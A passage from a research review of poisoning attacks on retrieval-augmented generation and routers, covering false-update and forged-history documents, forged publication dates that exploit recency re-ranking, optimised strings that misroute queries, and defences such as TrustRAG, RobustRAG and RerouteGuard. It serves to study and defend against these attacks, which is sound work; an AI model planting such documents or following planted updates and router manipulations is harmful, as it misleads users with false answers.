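| Dataset | PoisonedRAG | PoisonedRAG, correct passages added | CorruptRAG | CorruptRAG, correct passages added |
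|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% | 14% | 95–97% | 80–81% |
| HotpotQA | 83% | 1% | 97–98% | 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% | 17% | 92–96% | 72–77% |

The paper's discussion gives 1% for PoisonedRAG, but that figure applies only to HotpotQA. Defenders could not use this method in practice, because they would need to know the targeted questions and the right answers in advance. The results do fit the argument from Bayes' rule that extra copies of the correct answer undermine a bare assertion more than a false update, because a false update already accounts for why many sources disagree with it.

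Defences against *prompt injection*, in which a planted text gives the model an instruction, did not help. A detector that looked for instructions in retrieved text caught 83% to 96% of the texts in a prompt injection attack, but at most 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, which make a claim and give no explicit instruction. A keyword filter would probably fail too, since the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time on every dataset when any one of the words signalling an update was removed.

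### Forged histories: KEPo and ToxicRAG

Graph-based retrieval systems extract people, things and relations from the documents, link them in a network, and search that network instead of searching the passages directly. An isolated false claim has few links to the rest of the network, so the system is less likely to retrieve it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) overcame this in *KEPo* by forging a history that leads from the true fact to the false one, which links the false claim to genuine material.

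The researchers tested KEPo on a simplified version of GraphRAG, a graph-based system from Microsoft. When the system searched for individual items related to the question, KEPo succeeded 72.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.1% for the CorruptRAG attack. When it searched summaries of whole clusters, KEPo succeeded 31.7% of the time and CorruptRAG 18.7%. Both attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on ordinary RAG, so the forged history seems to help mainly by connecting the claim to the graph. In one test on LightRAG, another graph-based system, removing the connecting steps from the history cut KEPo's success rate from 63.3% to 36.6%.

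*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also extended the false update into a story, with invented events that explain the change and authorities that endorse it. One example gives Greg Wise's role as Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility* to Hugh Grant, who was also in the film. On four small models and three datasets, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. It had the highest success rate of five attacks in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations and tied for the highest in the other.

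ToxicRAG's lead of up to 11 points over the next best attack is uncertain. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and two of the three collections held no more than 200 genuine passages. Lu and colleagues tested no defences.

### Five attacks on stronger models

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five attacks on eight models, using one planted document per question. They used 100 questions from each of three datasets and kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. Their own attack, DenialRAG, names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it, such as an error in earlier sources. This overlaps with a false update, but its main claim is usually that the old answer was a mistake, not that it has become outdated.

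The table gives average attack success rates over the three datasets:

| What the planted document does | Four cheaper models | Four stronger models | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 54.7% | 42.8% | 40.7% |
| Cites invented authorities (AuthChain) | 73.9% | 49.3% | 38.0% |
| Uses direct prompt injection | 77.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| Claims an update (CorruptRAG) | 76.5% | 64.7% | 78.7% |
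| Denies the correct answer (DenialRAG) | 83.5% | 53.2% | 39.7% |

On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, the false update was the most successful attack on all three datasets, succeeding 76% of the time on Natural Questions, 91% on HotpotQA and 69% on MS-MARCO. On GPT-5.2, prompt injection was more successful, at 91% to 99% compared with 80% to 91% for the false update.

DenialRAG lost 30 points between the cheaper and the stronger models, while CorruptRAG lost 12. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model with better knowledge can check whether an answer was ever correct, but cannot check from memory alone whether the answer has since been replaced. They did not test this explanation directly.

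They did test the denial's contribution to DenialRAG on four of the models. Removing the denial, so that the document only asserted the false answer, lowered the attack's success rate by 17.1 percentage points on average. Keeping the denial without naming the correct answer lowered it by about 9 points. Accounting for the competing answer therefore makes a planted document more effective, as the argument from Bayes' rule suggests, though this experiment varied denials and not false updates.

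Success rates depend heavily on how the test is set up. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 36% to 57% of questions with GPT-4o in this comparison, but on 85% to 89% in the original tests. The two studies chose and scored their questions differently. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Their ranking of the attacks is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

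### Checking documents against the model's memory

Two defences compare retrieved text with what the model already knows. The aim of *Astute RAG* (2024) was to cope with poor retrieval, with no attacker in mind. As *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes it, the method has three stages:

1. The model writes passages from memory about the question, deciding for itself how many.
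2. It combines these with the retrieved passages, labels each by source, groups those that agree, and filters out unreliable or irrelevant ones. It can repeat this stage.
3. It proposes an answer from each group and picks one, considering the source, how many passages agree, how thorough they are, and its own confidence.

*TrustRAG* (2025) first clusters the retrieved passages and removes suspicious ones. It then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge and has the model assess which information is reliable. In one set of its own tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced attack success rates from 93–99% to 2–7%. Clustering should work best when an attacker plants several similar texts, because a single document does not form a cluster.

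Zhurekbay and colleagues tested both methods against all five attacks. They also included RobustRAG, which splits the passages into groups, answers from each group separately and takes a vote. RobustRAG doesn't compare the passages with the model's memory, but it limits how many votes a single document can influence. The table shows how often CorruptRAG succeeded, averaged over the three datasets:

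| Model | No defence | TrustRAG | Astute RAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 72% | 51% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 58% | 35% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 67% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 61% | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 36% | 49% | 11% |

Astute RAG cut the attack's success rate to between 4% and 8% on GPT-5.2, depending on the dataset, but the rate remained between 52% and 77% on GPT-5-mini. A weaker memory can't fully explain this gap, because the method worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model, than on GPT-5-mini. The models may differ in how well they follow the method's three stages, but the comparison does not establish the cause.

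Even with the TrustRAG defense, CorruptRAG succeeded 69% to 74% of the time on GPT-5.2. On that model, TrustRAG cut average success by 13 points for CorruptRAG and 28 points for DenialRAG. This fits the idea that a claimed change (CorruptRAG) is harder to check against the model's memory than a claimed mistake (DenialRAG).

TrustRAG also did poorly against a different kind of planted text. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested it with documents optimised to survive each stage of a RAG system. Most of the paper's tests did not involve false updates. Across five datasets, the attack succeeded 26.0% of the time with TrustRAG and 27.5% with no defence.

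They also prompted a model to look for contradictions among the passages before answering. On two datasets, this lowered attack success only from 34% to 24%. According to Yu and colleagues, the model sometimes identified a contradiction while reasoning but still endorsed the planted claim. A system that detects conflicts therefore also needs a rule for handling them.

### What the kind of question adds

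Neither TrustRAG nor Astute RAG estimates how likely a fact is to change, and a routing rule can supply that estimate. Most of the targeted questions in these studies have settled answers, such as who won the first World Cup, which county a Californian town is in, or how many episodes a past television season had. A router that had the model answer such questions from memory, with the retrieved passages removed, would keep the false update from reaching the model.

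If the system keeps the retrieved passages, it should treat a claim that a stable fact has changed as a warning sign. For example, a page that reports new data on who won a match in 1930 deserves less trust. Some stable facts get revised, so the system should require stronger evidence for a change without ruling it out.

The odds formula shows how much the kind of question matters. Suppose a system would retrieve a page announcing a change 90% of the time if the change had happened. Suppose it would also retrieve such a page 5% of the time if nothing had changed, because of attackers. The page then multiplies the odds of a change by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The starting chances below are for a one-year-old model. The first is an assumption, and the others come from the formula for staleness given earlier:

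| Question | Chance of a change before reading the page | Chance after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| A country's capital | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| A fact that changes every 50 years on average | 2% | 27% |
| A head of government who changes every 4 years on average | 22% | 84% |

The system should reject a page that claims a new capital but accept one that claims a new head of government, which would be the right choice about five times in six. In the sixth case the page is planted, and the system can't use this calculation to tell it from the other five. If attackers planted such pages for half of all unchanged facts, a page would multiply the odds of a real change by only 1.8, and the chance that the head of government had changed would be 34%. The system should then keep the remembered name, so it needs to know how common attacks are to choose well.

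A false update is most likely to succeed when the question is about a fact that changes often, because the router then relies on the retrieved text over the model's memory. The model's disagreement with the document doesn't show that the update is false, since a real change would produce the same disagreement. An instruction to use only the document would increase the risk, because models tend to follow it even when the document is false.

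Requiring support from other documents has a cost on these questions too. Yu and colleagues' own defence, Cordon-MAS, has one model turn the documents into short claims, and another model writes the answer from the claims that pass a check. The check gives each claim a risk score

R = I × (1 − S),

where I is how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects a claim if R exceeds 0.65.

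If the first page to report a new chief executive has an I of 0.9 and no other page agrees yet, R is 0.9 and the system rejects the page, as it would a planted page with the same scores. Once half of the claims from other documents agree, R falls to 0.45 and the claim passes. An attacker can supply that agreement by planting more documents, and planted documents that supported one another got past the check 70.3% of the time. Cordon-MAS reduced average attack success to 2.1% in the main tests, but it declined to answer 40% of questions when nobody had tampered with the collection. RobustRAG's vote may have a similar problem, because older passages can outvote a true update that appears in only one passage.

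### The missing test on volatile questions

None of the studies of false updates described here measures how often the updates succeed on volatile questions alone. Regrouping the existing results by volatility would give only a rough answer, because only 10% to 18% of Natural Questions is volatile, depending on the classifier, or about 10 to 18 questions in a sample of 100.

Chen and colleagues tested the KEPo attack on datasets that included one drawn from clinical guidelines, which doctors revise, and one drawn from fiction written before the twentieth century, whose plots can't change. When GraphRAG searched for individual items, KEPo succeeded on 63.2% of the medical questions and 70.3% of the fiction questions. When it searched summaries, the rates were 43.3% for medicine and 41.6% for fiction. Questions whose answers could plausibly change were not consistently easier to attack. But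 the datasets also differ in subject, style and difficulty, and the models probably knew little about the fiction, which the dataset's designers chose for its obscurity.

The other is Wang and colleagues' experiment in *PURPOSE*, described earlier, in which poisoning left ordinary RAG about equally accurate on changing and fixed facts. That result is an average over four attacks, so it does not show the effect of false updates alone.

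Zhurekbay and colleagues did not measure accuracy on clean collections or how often systems accepted true updates under the defences, so their results do not show whether a defence that blocks false updates also blocks true ones. A proper test would use facts that might have changed since the model's training ended. The collection would contain a true update for some questions and a planted false one of similar length and quality for others, and the test would report how often the system accepted each kind.

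## Publication dates and outdated documents

When a router sends a volatile question to the retrieved text, the system may find documents of different ages that give different answers. If it follows the newest, as seems natural, an attacker can mislead it with a false update. Outdated pages cause errors even without an attack.

Similarity search does little to separate old versions of a document from new ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company changes a policy from 30 days to 60, both versions match a question about it almost equally well.

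### Genuine documents that no longer apply

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 questions whose official answer has reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine of deference to federal agencies, so a legal summary that was accurate in 2023 now gives the wrong rule.

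They gave each model one outdated document, drawn from a real official source, and told it to follow the document over its own knowledge. An answer counts as *poisoned* if the model was right without the document and wrong with it. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that this happened to:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
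| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. Given outdated documents, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine but only 12 of 46 in law. Instructing models to follow the document raised the share of correct medical answers they abandoned from 37% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 66% for Llama-3.1-8B, on the same questions. When the document was current, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, so they followed both current and outdated documents.

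Sending stable questions to memory does not prevent these errors, because they occur on volatile questions, which still go to the context. For every poisoned answer, the model had already learned the newer answer, so memory was the better source.

Comparing the document's date with the end of the model's training could catch some of these cases. A document written before training ended can't describe later changes, so it gives little reason to override a firm memory. But models often miss changes made shortly before their training ended. Without retrieval, 12 models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests correctly answered 88% to 100% of questions about long-settled medical reversals, but only 61% to 90% of questions about recent ones.

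### How well "follow the newest" works

In an idealised first test, Ahmed and colleagues applied a recency rule to sets of documents that included the current one with its correct date. Poisoned answers fell from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. They warn that this is not a realistic estimate of the protection, since a rule that picks the newest document can hardly fail when the current one is present and correctly dated.

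Their more realistic test used a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question. The system took the four documents closest to the question and re-ranked them by

score = 0.5 × cos + 0.5 × r + 0.1 × u.

Here cos is the document's similarity to the question, and r is the document's year, scaled so that the oldest year in the collection is 0 and the newest is 1. The last term, u, is 1 if the document contains wording about replacing earlier information, and 0 otherwise.

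Suppose the collection runs from 2005 to 2025. An outdated guideline from 2015 has a cos of 0.80 and an r of 0.5, so it scores 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The current guideline, from 2024, has a cos of 0.76 and an r of 0.95, so it ranks higher with a score of 0.38 + 0.475 = 0.855. If someone changes the old guideline's date to 2025, its score rises to 0.90 and it ranks above the current one. Adding a sentence that says it replaces earlier guidance raises its score to 1.00, so this formula rewards a false claim to be an update as well as a false date.

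The table shows the percentage of poisoned answers when the system ranked by similarity alone and when it used the re-ranking formula:

| Questions and model | Correct dates: similarity | Correct dates: re-ranked | No dates: similarity | No dates: re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 56.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
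| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

Correct dates cut poisoning by 5 to 10 percentage points, but more than half of the answers were still poisoned. One possible reason is that the year counts for half of the score, so a recent document about something else can outrank the right one. Without dates, none of the changes was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four fields, which was worse than ignoring dates.

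Telling a model to prefer recent text also doesn't fully protect it from outdated passages. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine that holds current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. Their prompt included today's date, the date each document last changed, and an instruction to prioritise the most current information. Given one current passage and two unhelpful ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly. When an outdated passage replaced one of the unhelpful ones, it answered 81% correctly and 14% wrongly. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 77% to 54%.

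The order of the passages also affected accuracy, in opposite directions for different models. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was right 90% of the time when the current passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B was right 42% of the time when the current passage came first and 70% when it came last.

Ouyang and colleagues also made the search engine rank older documents lower. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but also the share with a current, relevant one from 87% to 70%.

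A preference for new documents does the most harm on questions that don't need recent information. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored ranking systems on how high they placed the right passage, with 100 meaning always first. Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored 62.4 on questions about changing facts and 60.9 on Natural Questions, where the researchers had given the passages random dates. TempRALM, a method that adds a score for recency, raised the result on changing facts to 77.8 but cut the result on Natural Questions to 40.3.

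This is a good argument for classifying questions by volatility, since a router could apply the recency rule only where answers change. The router would still lose accuracy on stable questions it misclassified as volatile. An and colleagues found an alternative that needs no router. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the ranker's instructions in response to the ranker's mistakes. The best version for changing facts scored 79.2 on questions about such facts and 59.4 on Natural Questions.

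The newest document is the wrong choice when a question concerns the past. If a contract dispute arose in 2019, the court may need the law as it stood then. In one set of tests, *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that a model with web search did much better on recent legal questions than on older ones. This would be expected if the search tool returned current statutes. The paper calls its overall evidence for recency bias mixed.

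### Recency bias in re-ranking

Many systems use a language model to re-rank search results before another model answers from them. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an invented date changes the order.

In their *listwise* test, a model first ranked 100 passages for each query. The researchers then added a false publication date to the start of every passage, from 1926 for the first-ranked to 2025 for the last, in one-year steps. The model then ranked the passages again. If it had ranked them by date alone, newest first, the order would have reversed.

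In the pairwise test, the model chose which of two passages was more relevant, from pairs that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which the model switched. The pairwise test covered four open models and used only queries from 2021, while the listwise test used queries from 2021 and 2022.

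| Model | Top ten newer by, 2021 queries | Top ten newer by, 2022 queries | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.2 years | 3.0 years | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 years | 2.2 years | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 12.1% |
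| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 8.9% |

Each place in the list corresponds to one year, so a shift of 4.8 years means the new top ten had previously ranked 4.8 places lower, on average, than the old top ten. The largest move by a single passage was 95 places, with GPT-3.5-turbo.

These figures probably overstate the bias. The top ten began with the oldest dates in the list, so moving any other passage into it would make it newer. Random reshuffling would also make the top half of the list newer and the bottom half older, which is broadly what Fang and colleagues found. The pairwise test has a similar problem, because every reversal counts as a preference for the newer date. A control with the same date on every passage would have shown how much of the shift came from the dates themselves. All seven models are also old now.

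An and colleagues' results are compatible with Fang and colleagues', though they seem to show the opposite bias. An and colleagues gave 19 ranking systems timestamped passages, and 84% to 98% of the wrong passages that ranked above the right one were outdated. That share depends partly on how many of the wrong passages were outdated to begin with. In Fang and colleagues' pairwise test, the passages were about equally relevant, so a date could decide between them. In An and colleagues' test, an old passage could match the question better than the current one, and its date was often not enough to push it down. An attacker can combine both advantages by writing a passage that closely matches the question and giving it a recent date.

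### What a date can prove

A date helps only if the system can trust whoever supplied it. Dates reach a system from three places:

| Source of the date | Who controls it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| The text, such as "Published on 5 October 2026" | The author | Only that the author wrote that date |
| Page metadata, such as a "last modified" field | The operator of the website or platform | When the page last changed, if the operator is honest and the software is accurate |
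| The crawler's record of when it fetched the page | The search system | That the text existed by that time |

An attacker who runs a website controls the text and its metadata. On a platform such as Wikipedia, an editor can't choose an edit's timestamp, but a trivial correction still makes the page look recently updated. Fang and colleagues note that website owners have long used cosmetic edits to refresh "last updated" labels and rank higher in search results.

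A crawler's record is much harder to forge than the date on a page, and it can expose some false dates. If a page carries this week's date but the crawler stored the same text in 2023, the text is not new. The record can't show that a page is as old as its stated date, since the crawler may have found it late. If a passage was missing when the crawler visited on Monday and present when it returned on Friday, it was added to that page in between, although someone may have copied it from an older page.

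Models can mistake the date a document was collected for the date of its information. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of each of 595 Wikipedia pages. In one example, the older version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. Each version carried its true revision time and an invented collection date. One collection date was the day the question asked about, and the other was the day after.

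Swapping the two versions' collection dates reduced the share of correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Telling the models to ignore collection dates did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on a smaller set of pages. The effect was also small when both collection dates were months after the question date. But live search often fetches pages on the day of the question, so an old copy fetched that day could mislead a weaker model the same way.

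A document with an accurate date can still be false. An attacker who plants a page today doesn't need to forge its date, because the page really is the newest. Reliable dates help a system avoid pages that were written in good faith but are now outdated, but they also give a newly planted page an advantage over older, correct ones.

A publication date also doesn't show when information stops applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with the question dated once before the guidance changed and once after. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. Once the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, both models switched correctly in 47 to 50 cases. The smaller models improved much less.

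A publisher of statutes or the owner of a company archive can supply such end dates and record which version replaced which. On the open web, the only source for an end date may be a page announcing the change, and an attacker can write such a page.

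## How attackers can exploit the routing decision itself

False updates and forged dates deceive a system that is already following retrieved text. An attacker can also exploit the decision that comes before, in three ways:

| Method | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Target questions that the rule already sends to the context | Some documents in the collection | Roughly which questions those are |
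| Change a question so that the router classes it differently | Part of another person's question | What kind of wording sways the router |
| Plant text that the router reads when it classes a question | Some of the documents that the router reads | How the router uses them |

### Targeting questions that go to the context

Targeting questions that the router answers from retrieved text requires no more access than ordinary corpus poisoning. If the router relies on volatility, anyone can guess that it will use retrieved text for a question about a prime minister. If it relies on the model's confidence, the attacker can ask the service the question and see whether it searches, much as Amani and colleagues did with 1,000 prompts. Many attackers would choose such questions anyway, because they have more to gain from lying about products, companies and current news than about stable facts such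 as the capital of Australia.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* ran the same attacks on ordinary RAG, on Adaptive-RAG, which classifies the question, and on FLARE, which retrieves when the model is unsure of its draft. GPT-4o-mini answered 100 targeted questions from Natural Questions, reading five passages for each. The researchers planted five texts per question. They also built two enriched collections by adding 5 or 30 texts with the correct answer for each targeted question. The table gives attack success and accuracy as percentages:

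| Collection and attack | Ordinary RAG: attack success | Accuracy | Adaptive-RAG: attack success | Accuracy | FLARE: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, PoisonedRAG | 62 | 27 | 55 | 27 | 11 | 65 |
| Original, CorruptRAG (fixed wording) | 89 | 6 | 90 | 6 | 4 | 65 |
| Original, CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 88 | 4 | 83 | 4 | 12 | 64 |
| 5 correct texts added, PoisonedRAG | 11 | 65 | 6 | 66 | 4 | 71 |
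| 5 added, CorruptRAG (fixed wording) | 14 | 81 | 13 | 81 | 0 | 75 |
| 5 added, CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 50 | 36 | 42 | 37 | 4 | 72 |
| 30 added, PoisonedRAG | 3 | 89 | 1 | 87 | 0 | 77 |
| 30 added, CorruptRAG (fixed wording) | 0 | 97 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 76 |
| 30 added, CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 20 | 74 | 19 | 73 | 2 | 75 |

Adaptive-RAG gave almost no protection. Its accuracy was within two points of ordinary RAG's in every row, so its classifier probably sent nearly every question to retrieval. FLARE's scores suggest that GPT-4o-mini can answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly from memory, so accuracy on the original collection would have been well above 4% to 6% if the classifier had skipped retrieval for many questions.

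FLARE resisted every attack in the table, and the researchers say this is because it skips unnecessary searches. If FLARE behaves like ordinary RAG whenever it searches, dividing its attack success rate by ordinary RAG's suggests it searched for roughly 4% to 18% of questions on the original collection.

Another possible explanation is that FLARE's searches miss the planted texts. These texts contain the user's exact question so that the retriever finds them, but FLARE, in its original design, searches with the model's draft instead. In a separate test, the researchers had a system use the preceding conversation to rephrase the question before searching. The rewritten CorruptRAG attack then succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 88% for ordinary RAG. The correct texts added to the enriched collections also open with the exact question, so both explanations fit FLARE's modest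 gains from them. Counting FLARE's searches would help distinguish between the two.

FLARE resists attacks, but it is much less accurate than ordinary RAG when there is no attack. In the collection with 30 correct texts per question, the retriever never returned the fixed-wording CorruptRAG texts, so that row measures accuracy without planted passages. Ordinary RAG scored 97% and FLARE 76%. That collection is unusually favorable to retrieval, but there is probably a gap in the original collection too. There, ordinary RAG answered 82% of the targeted questions correctly before any attack, while FLARE scored 64% to 68% under the seven attacks that aimed at a chosen false answer. If FLARE would also score about 66% without an attack, ordinary RAG remains more accurate until attackers have used the rewritten CorruptRAG on about a fifth of all questions, since 0.82 − 0.78 × α falls to 0.66 when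 α is 0.21.

The benchmark also understates what a selective attacker could do, because its questions were drawn at random, without favouring those on which FLARE would search. If skipped searches explain FLARE's resistance, an attacker who targeted only questions that make the model unsure would succeed about as often as against ordinary RAG. A volatility router has the same weakness, which the attacker in the earlier worked example exploited by leaving stable questions alone.

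### Changing how the router classes a question

The best evidence on this method comes from a different kind of router, which saves money by sending easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive one. It scores each question and uses the expensive model if the score reaches a threshold. A volatility classifier also scores questions, so similar attacks might work on it, but these experiments did not involve a choice between memory and retrieved text.

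Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, looked for a short string that would raise the score of any question it preceded:

1. Start with a string of identical tokens.
2. Pick a position at random and try 32 random replacements there.
3. Keep the version that the router scores highest, and repeat up to 100 times.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the string moved 73% to 100% of the cheap model's questions to the expensive one, depending on the router and the dataset. The attack succeeded every time on the router most like EG-E5, the volatility classifier described earlier. That router uses a small text encoder called BERT. Plain instructions such as "Treat the following query as complex" did not work well. The strings rarely affected the answers, so a user might not notice the attack.

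Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested both directions on four routers of the same kind. The ranges below show how often an attack changed the router's choice on school mathematics problems:

| What the attacker uses | Towards the expensive model | Towards the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| The router's scores | 86–99% | 10–95% |
| A readable phrase written by GPT-4o, without the target router's scores | 41–90% | 18–77% |
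| The router's internal gradients (one router only) | 69% | 9% |

Pushing questions towards the cheap model was usually harder than pushing them towards the expensive one, perhaps because almost any added text makes a question look more complex. A volatility router may also be easier to exploit by sending volatile questions to the model's memory, which does damage without any planted documents. An attacker who sends a stable question to the retrieved context must also plant documents there.

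An attacker might not need an optimised string to make a volatility router misclassify a question. Adding "as of this month" to "What is the capital of Australia?" hardly changes the meaning but makes the question look volatile. Unified Active Retrieval would be even easier to manipulate, because it is designed to retrieve whenever the user asks for a search. An attacker who could add text to the question would only need to write "Retrieve information first".

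Getting access to the question is harder. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could be a user who wants an expensive model at a cheap model's price. Users have no such reason to misroute their own factual questions, so an attacker would have to reach someone else's, for instance through a malicious browser extension or a shared prompt template. That access would also let the attacker insert a false statement directly, so the main reason to change the route instead is that a few harmless-looking words about time are less conspicuous.

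Attackers can adapt to evade filters that detect altered questions. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter that flags questions with unusually high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text. For one router, it caught 97% of altered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When the researchers searched for strings that looked more natural, the same filter caught none of the altered questions.

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector, RerouteGuard, to compare each new question with four normal ones and take a majority vote on whether it belongs with them. It classified 99% to 100% of test questions correctly, with average false alarms below 2.5%. Its accuracy on genuinely complex questions was 96%. Attackers who optimised against both the router and the detector still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time with full access, but never when they saw only the scores.

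Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If attackers altered one question in 1,000, a rate of 2.5% would produce about 25 false alarms for every real attack. RerouteGuard blocks the questions it flags, which would annoy many innocent users. A system that chooses between memory and retrieved text could instead answer flagged questions from both sources. The detector was also trained on strings made by the same methods as those in the main test, so its results are weak evidence of whether it would catch a phrase like "as of this month".

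### Planting text that the router reads

A router that uses only the question can't detect when a usually stable fact has started to change. Suppose a model's training had ended in July 2006. The router would have treated "How many planets are there in the solar system?" as a stable question about a famous subject and had the model answer it from memory. In August 2006 astronomers reclassified Pluto, and the remembered answer of nine became wrong. RecencyQA's event-dependent questions raise the same problem for facts that change in bursts.

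A router that reads current documents could have responded to the news about Pluto, but it would also have responded to invented news. An attacker could plant a report that astronomers will soon vote on restoring Pluto, which could make the router class the question as volatile, and then plant a second page with a false count of the planets. A single false update can do both, because it announces a change and supplies the new answer.

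In the earlier calculation, one page announcing a move raised the chance that a country's capital had changed from 0.01% to only 0.2%. If the router first uses that page to classify the capital as the kind of fact that changes every four years, the starting chance becomes 22%. The same page then raises it to 84%, because the system has counted the page twice, once to classify the question and once to answer it.

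One remedy is to keep the starting chance at 0.01% and adjust it only by the strength of each document's evidence. If every independent page multiplies the odds by 18, two pages bring the chance to 3%, three to 37% and four to 91%. The system could still detect a real but surprising change after several reports. But an attacker could plant four pages, so the calculation is safe only if the system can recognise pages that share a source.

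Other signals have similar weaknesses. A router could estimate volatility from how often people edit an encyclopaedia entry, but an attacker can edit the entry too. Conversation history can also be exploited. The multi-turn system in the poisoning benchmark rewrites each question using the whole conversation. If a volatility router used the same history, a planted document that shaped one answer could affect how the router classified the next question.

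### Possible defences

Keeping the routing rule secret helps only sometimes. Shafran and colleagues optimised strings on open routers, then tried them on commercial routers whose workings they did not know. The strings moved 79% to 91% of the cheap model's questions to the expensive one on Unify, but only 15% to 21% on NotDiamond. On OpenRouter, 9 of 40 strings rerouted every question that normally went to the service's usual model, and the others had no effect.

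Zhang and colleagues' attack with readable phrases is a weaker test of secrecy as a defense than it seems. The attacker did not see the target router's workings, but the researchers chose the example questions using the same four routers they later attacked. Even when a router's workings are secret, an attacker can tell that a question about today's share price needs current text.

Choosing a router at random for each question would probably do little against strings that fool many routers at once. Zhang and colleagues tested a majority vote of four routers instead, and the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Against the individual routers, average success rates ranged from 93% to 100%, so about 96% of attacks would have succeeded if the router had been picked at random.

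Randomly choosing between memory and retrieved text substantially reduces accuracy on volatile questions. In the earlier worked example, answering volatile questions from memory lowered accuracy by 60 points when the collection was clean. Answering a random tenth of them from memory would therefore lower accuracy on that class by 6 points, while an attacker who had planted documents would still reach the other nine-tenths. Randomising might make more sense for questions close to the router's threshold, where the two sources are about equally good.

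The system could address the dilemma more directly by judging volatility only from trusted sources, such as an election calendar, a publisher's list of amended laws, or a table of how often each kind of fact changes. An attacker could then no longer change a question's class by planting a web page, but could still plant a false answer to a question that is already volatile. None of these three studies tests this defence. Its main limitation is coverage, since no calendar lists sudden resignations, and few services could maintain a list for every subject users ask about. A small set of trusted news feeds would catch more changes but miss many local ones.

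Requiring more independent sources for volatile questions has been tested the most, though only indirectly. In the benchmark, adding 30 correct texts per question cut the rewritten CorruptRAG attack's success rate against ordinary RAG from 88% to 20%. But the researchers wrote those texts knowing the question and the answer, and just after a real change there may be few correct pages. Reading more passages is not enough either. On the original collection, most attacks stayed effective however many passages the system read, because the extra passages rarely contained the correct answer. With five correct texts added, CorruptRAG became more effective as the system read more passages.

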